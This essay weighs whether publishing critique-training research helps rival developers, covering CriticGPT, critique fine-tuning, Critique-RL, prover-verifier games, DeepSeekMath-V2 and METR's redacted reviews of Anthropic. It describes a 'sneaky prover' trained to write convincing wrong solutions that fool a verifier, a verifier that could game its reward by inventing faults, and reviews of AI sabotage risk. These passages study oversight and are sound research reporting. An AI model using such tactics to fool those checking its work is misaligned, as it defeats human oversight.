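To settle the question, a study would need to plant bugs, as the CriticGPT experiments did, and measure how many of them human reviewers find with and without the critic's help. It would also need to measure how many problems the same critic can solve before and after critique training.

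## What publishing critic research gives to other developers

OpenAI published its work on critics partly so that other companies could make their models safer. Those companies could also use it to make their models better at mathematics and programming, which is a reason to keep some of it private. How much the papers helped other developers depends on what those developers would have built without them.

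### What the reference lists show

In the March 2025 version of their paper on critique fine-tuning (CFT), Wang and colleagues cite neither OpenAI's 2022 paper on self-critiquing models nor its paper on CriticGPT. They would probably have cited OpenAI's critic research if CFT had grown out of it. They describe teaching AI to critique as a long-standing goal in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, and the closest earlier work they name is a reward model that writes a critique before it scores an answer.

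CFT's inventors do cite other safety research. They treat OpenAI's paper on process supervision as work on reward models. They mention Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers to make them less harmful, among attempts to improve a model with its own feedback. They therefore knew some safety research on critiques, and they read it as research on raising performance.

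Xi and colleagues, who developed Critique-RL, cite both OpenAI papers as work on scalable oversight. Most of these citations are background, but one credits Saunders and colleagues for the distinction between a critic's ability to tell good answers from bad ones and its ability to give helpful feedback. Critique-RL's two training stages are built on that distinction. Five of the researchers work at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops its own language models, so a concept from safety research had reached a commercial developer, which used it to improve both performance and oversight. With the trained critic's help, a 7-billion-parameter solver's score on MATH rose from 45.7 to 58.4. The critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a critic trained only by imitation.

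Even this doesn't show that Xi and colleagues needed the OpenAI papers. Researchers often choose a method first and look for related work while writing. Xi and colleagues might also have drawn the same distinction from their own early results, in which each simple reward improved one kind of verdict and made the other worse.

A missing citation is weak evidence too, because an idea can reach people through a talk, a blog post, another paper or even a product. The version of GPT-4o that wrote Wang and colleagues' critiques dates from November 2024, about five months after OpenAI said it was starting to use models like CriticGPT in its RLHF labelling. If that work made GPT-4o a better critic, the CFT models benefited from it without anybody citing it. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't published the details of GPT-4o's training.

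### Ideas, recipes, data and weights

A developer can disclose a method at several levels. It might share only the idea, for example that a model can catch bugs that people miss. It can also share the recipe, meaning the prompts, rewards and settings that make the idea work. Releasing the training data saves others from collecting their own, and releasing the weights saves them from training a model as well. For CriticGPT, OpenAI published the idea and most of the recipe but did not release the training data.

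Open projects managed without that data. The table compares what two of them used and what they published.

| | Critique fine-tuning | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Open models from Alibaba and DeepSeek | Open models, mainly from Alibaba |
| Critiques to imitate | 50,000, written by GPT-4o | 6,000, without a stronger teacher |
| Source of verdicts | GPT-4o's judgment | Answer keys of public datasets |
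| Training | One pass of supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then two stages of reinforcement learning with 500 steps each |
| Processors | 8 Nvidia H100s for an hour | 8 Nvidia A800s |
| Published | Prompts, settings and a trained model | Method, settings and code |

CFT's instruction to GPT-4o is three sentences long, and one more sentence covers most of the training settings. A competent team that had heard only the idea could probably have reconstructed the recipe, so there was little else to protect.

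The teacher model, GPT-4o, was much harder to replace. The later one-problem experiment used seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic as teachers. OpenAI kept CriticGPT's data private, but other researchers could still train on critiques because they could have GPT-4o write 50,000 new ones. OpenAI probably contributed more to CFT by selling access to GPT-4o than by publishing its critic research.

Because CFT depends on a teacher, publishing it probably helps developers who are behind more than those who are ahead. The teachers in Wang and colleagues' experiments were all stronger than the students, and the company with the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. It could try critiques from its own model or a weaker one, but those experiments don't show whether this would work.

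Reinforcement learning on verdicts doesn't have this limit. Xi and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on stronger teachers, and in their preliminary experiments an open 3-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques instead of GPT-4o. Their method still needs answer keys, but those are public for most of the problems researchers use.

### Prover-verifier games and the universal verifier

Leading developers may use critic research in ways they never publish. In 2025, journalists reported that OpenAI was training its models with a "universal verifier", and some outsiders have connected this verifier to the company's safety research on prover-verifier games.

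In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to make a strong model's solutions easy for people to check. Rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems had made its answers more accurate but its solutions harder to follow. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

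The researchers' remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a weak one, the verifier. Both belonged to the GPT-4 family, but the prover had used roughly a thousand times as much computation in pretraining. Training alternated between two steps:

1. The verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct, using a balanced mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The researchers told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that did.

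Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution. Let *q* be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role, meaning that it is correct from a helpful prover or incorrect from a sneaky one, and 0 otherwise. The reward *r* must satisfy

*r*(*v*, 1) > *r*(*v*′, 0) for all *v* and *v*′,

and *r*(*v*, 1) must rise with *v*. The helpful prover can therefore never gain by writing a wrong solution, however convincing, and among correct solutions it earns the most for those that best convince the verifier.

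The sneaky prover gives the verifier harder and harder practice. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover calculated 5 × 9 as 36, which is easy to spot. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and reached 75 without an arithmetic error.

During training, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. As the researchers had hoped, solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model rewarded for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. A rival that wanted only a better solver would have had little reason to copy the method as published.

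#### What journalists reported

The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* describes OpenAI's universal verifier as a system that automatically rates the quality of a model's answers, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. The article draws on *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, a 2025 report by the technology news outlet The Information. OpenAI reportedly also used the verifier in the model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek suggested that the reinforcement learning system could become the basis for artificial general intelligence.

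These press reports explain what the verifier does but not how OpenAI trained it. If they are right, a model that judges answers had become an important tool for making OpenAI's systems more capable. They don't show that the tool came from safety research, and The Decoder doesn't mention prover-verifier games.

The connection comes from public guesses by people who had no evidence from inside OpenAI. *Is OpenAI's o1 architecture hidden in plain sight*, posted on the site of the software company Weights & Biases the day after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, speculated that prover-verifier games were at the model's core. Later, ProverEstimator, a pseudonymous forum user, wondered whether the universal verifier worked like a form of AI debate that the user considered similar to prover-verifier games.

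In their 2024 paper, Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on problems with known answers and left problems without answer keys for future work. Creative writing has no answer key, so OpenAI would have needed a further step to build a verifier for it. The company could have built on its earlier work, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

Such knowledge can leave a company through departing staff as well as through papers. Judging by a footnote, three of the six people who wrote the prover-verifier paper had left OpenAI by the time it appeared.

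#### An openly documented verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write and judge mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check against an answer key. (This is not the Shao group that tested random rewards.) Experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 for rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatally flawed, and a verifier learned to list each proof's faults and predict its score. Because the verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing the faults, the team also trained it to check critiques, and penalised critiques whose faults were not real. The model that wrote the proofs then earned 0.76 times its proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for assessing that proof accurately. It could therefore earn 0.24 for correctly explaining why a fatally flawed proof failed,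 but nothing for calling that proof perfect. With a great deal of computing time, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. DeepSeek released the model and described the method, but it did not report a version trained without the self-assessment reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed.

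### Would others have found it anyway?

DeepSeek's work gives some support to the argument that other developers would have discovered critique training by themselves. Shao and colleagues cite none of OpenAI's papers on critics or prover-verifier games, yet they check the verifier's criticisms in a way that resembles the critic of critics Saunders and colleagues had discussed three years earlier. The DeepSeek team says it added this check to address a weakness in its own reward, which suggests that a team can reach the same idea by working on the same problem.

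However, not all of these papers are independent discoveries. Yubo Wang and Wenhu Chen worked on CFT, its one-problem version and Critique-Coder, so those three count as one. All of this work also came after OpenAI had publicly shown that critics could help people, and we can't know what would have happened without that.

A company that announces a success can help other developers even if it keeps every detail of the method private. Shao and colleagues described the gold-medal result of an internal Google DeepMind model as an "existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs. A team that knows something is possible has more reason to keep going after its first attempts fail.

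Opponents of publishing can reply that methods needing little computing spread fastest. CFT needs so little that a great many people could try it in the week it appeared. But such methods are also easier to discover. Suppose, with an invented number, that each group with enough computing has a 5% chance per month of thinking of the experiment, running it and publishing the result.

- If 20 groups can afford it, the chance that at least one of them publishes in a given month is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, and the average wait is about a month and a half.
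- If only 2 groups can afford it, the monthly chance is 1 − 0.95² = 10%, and the average wait is about 10 months.

On these assumptions, withholding a cheap recipe delays other developers by weeks, and withholding the result of an expensive experiment delays them much longer. For example, because of the cost, McAleese and colleagues did not determine which setting of CriticGPT is best for training ChatGPT. A company that paid to find out would help its rivals far more by publishing the result than OpenAI did by publishing the idea of CriticGPT.

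The argument that other people would find a method within weeks anyway also weakens one reason to publish it, because early publication would then give safety researchers only a few weeks' advantage. For methods that need little compute, the larger benefit of publishing is probably that other groups can test them. After Wang and colleagues published theirs, other groups tested it and found that it worked much less well on several models outside the Qwen family.

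How much leading developers could gain from these papers depends on whether the effect holds in much larger models. No public study has measured the CFT effect at the scale of leading models. The largest model in Wang and colleagues' experiments had 14 billion parameters, and results were mixed for models that already reasoned well. A leading company could test this privately, but it would have a commercial reason not to publish a positive result.

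### What developers hold back

Anthropic recently had to decide how much to reveal when evidence relevant to safety could also help its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to private data but had the right to redact anything not already public.

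METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning against the missing evidence.

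METR could still disagree with the company under this arrangement. Its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared METR's findings with the company's August report, which METR had read in a private version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

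Redactions seem to have mattered less in reviews of other risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger of AI agents acting against the companies that use them, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages the company had cut from the public version. These few cases suggest that companies protect evidence about how to speed up AI research more closely than evidence about how their models misbehave.

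Critic research can produce both kinds of evidence. A competitor would learn little about how to build a better model from the number of planted bugs that people find with a critic's help. It would learn more from a measurement of how much critique training improves a leading model's problem-solving, because it could then judge whether the method was worth the money. A company might redact this second result for the reason Anthropic has given, although outsiders need it to judge how large the capabilities externality is. OpenAI has promised to share alignment research when that is safe, which leaves the company to decide such cases.

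A developer could show the measurement to an outside evaluator, as Anthropic did with its evidence on research speed. The evaluator could report whether the externality was large without publishing the recipe. Other researchers would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, and the evaluator would have to trust that the developer had shown it the relevant experiments.
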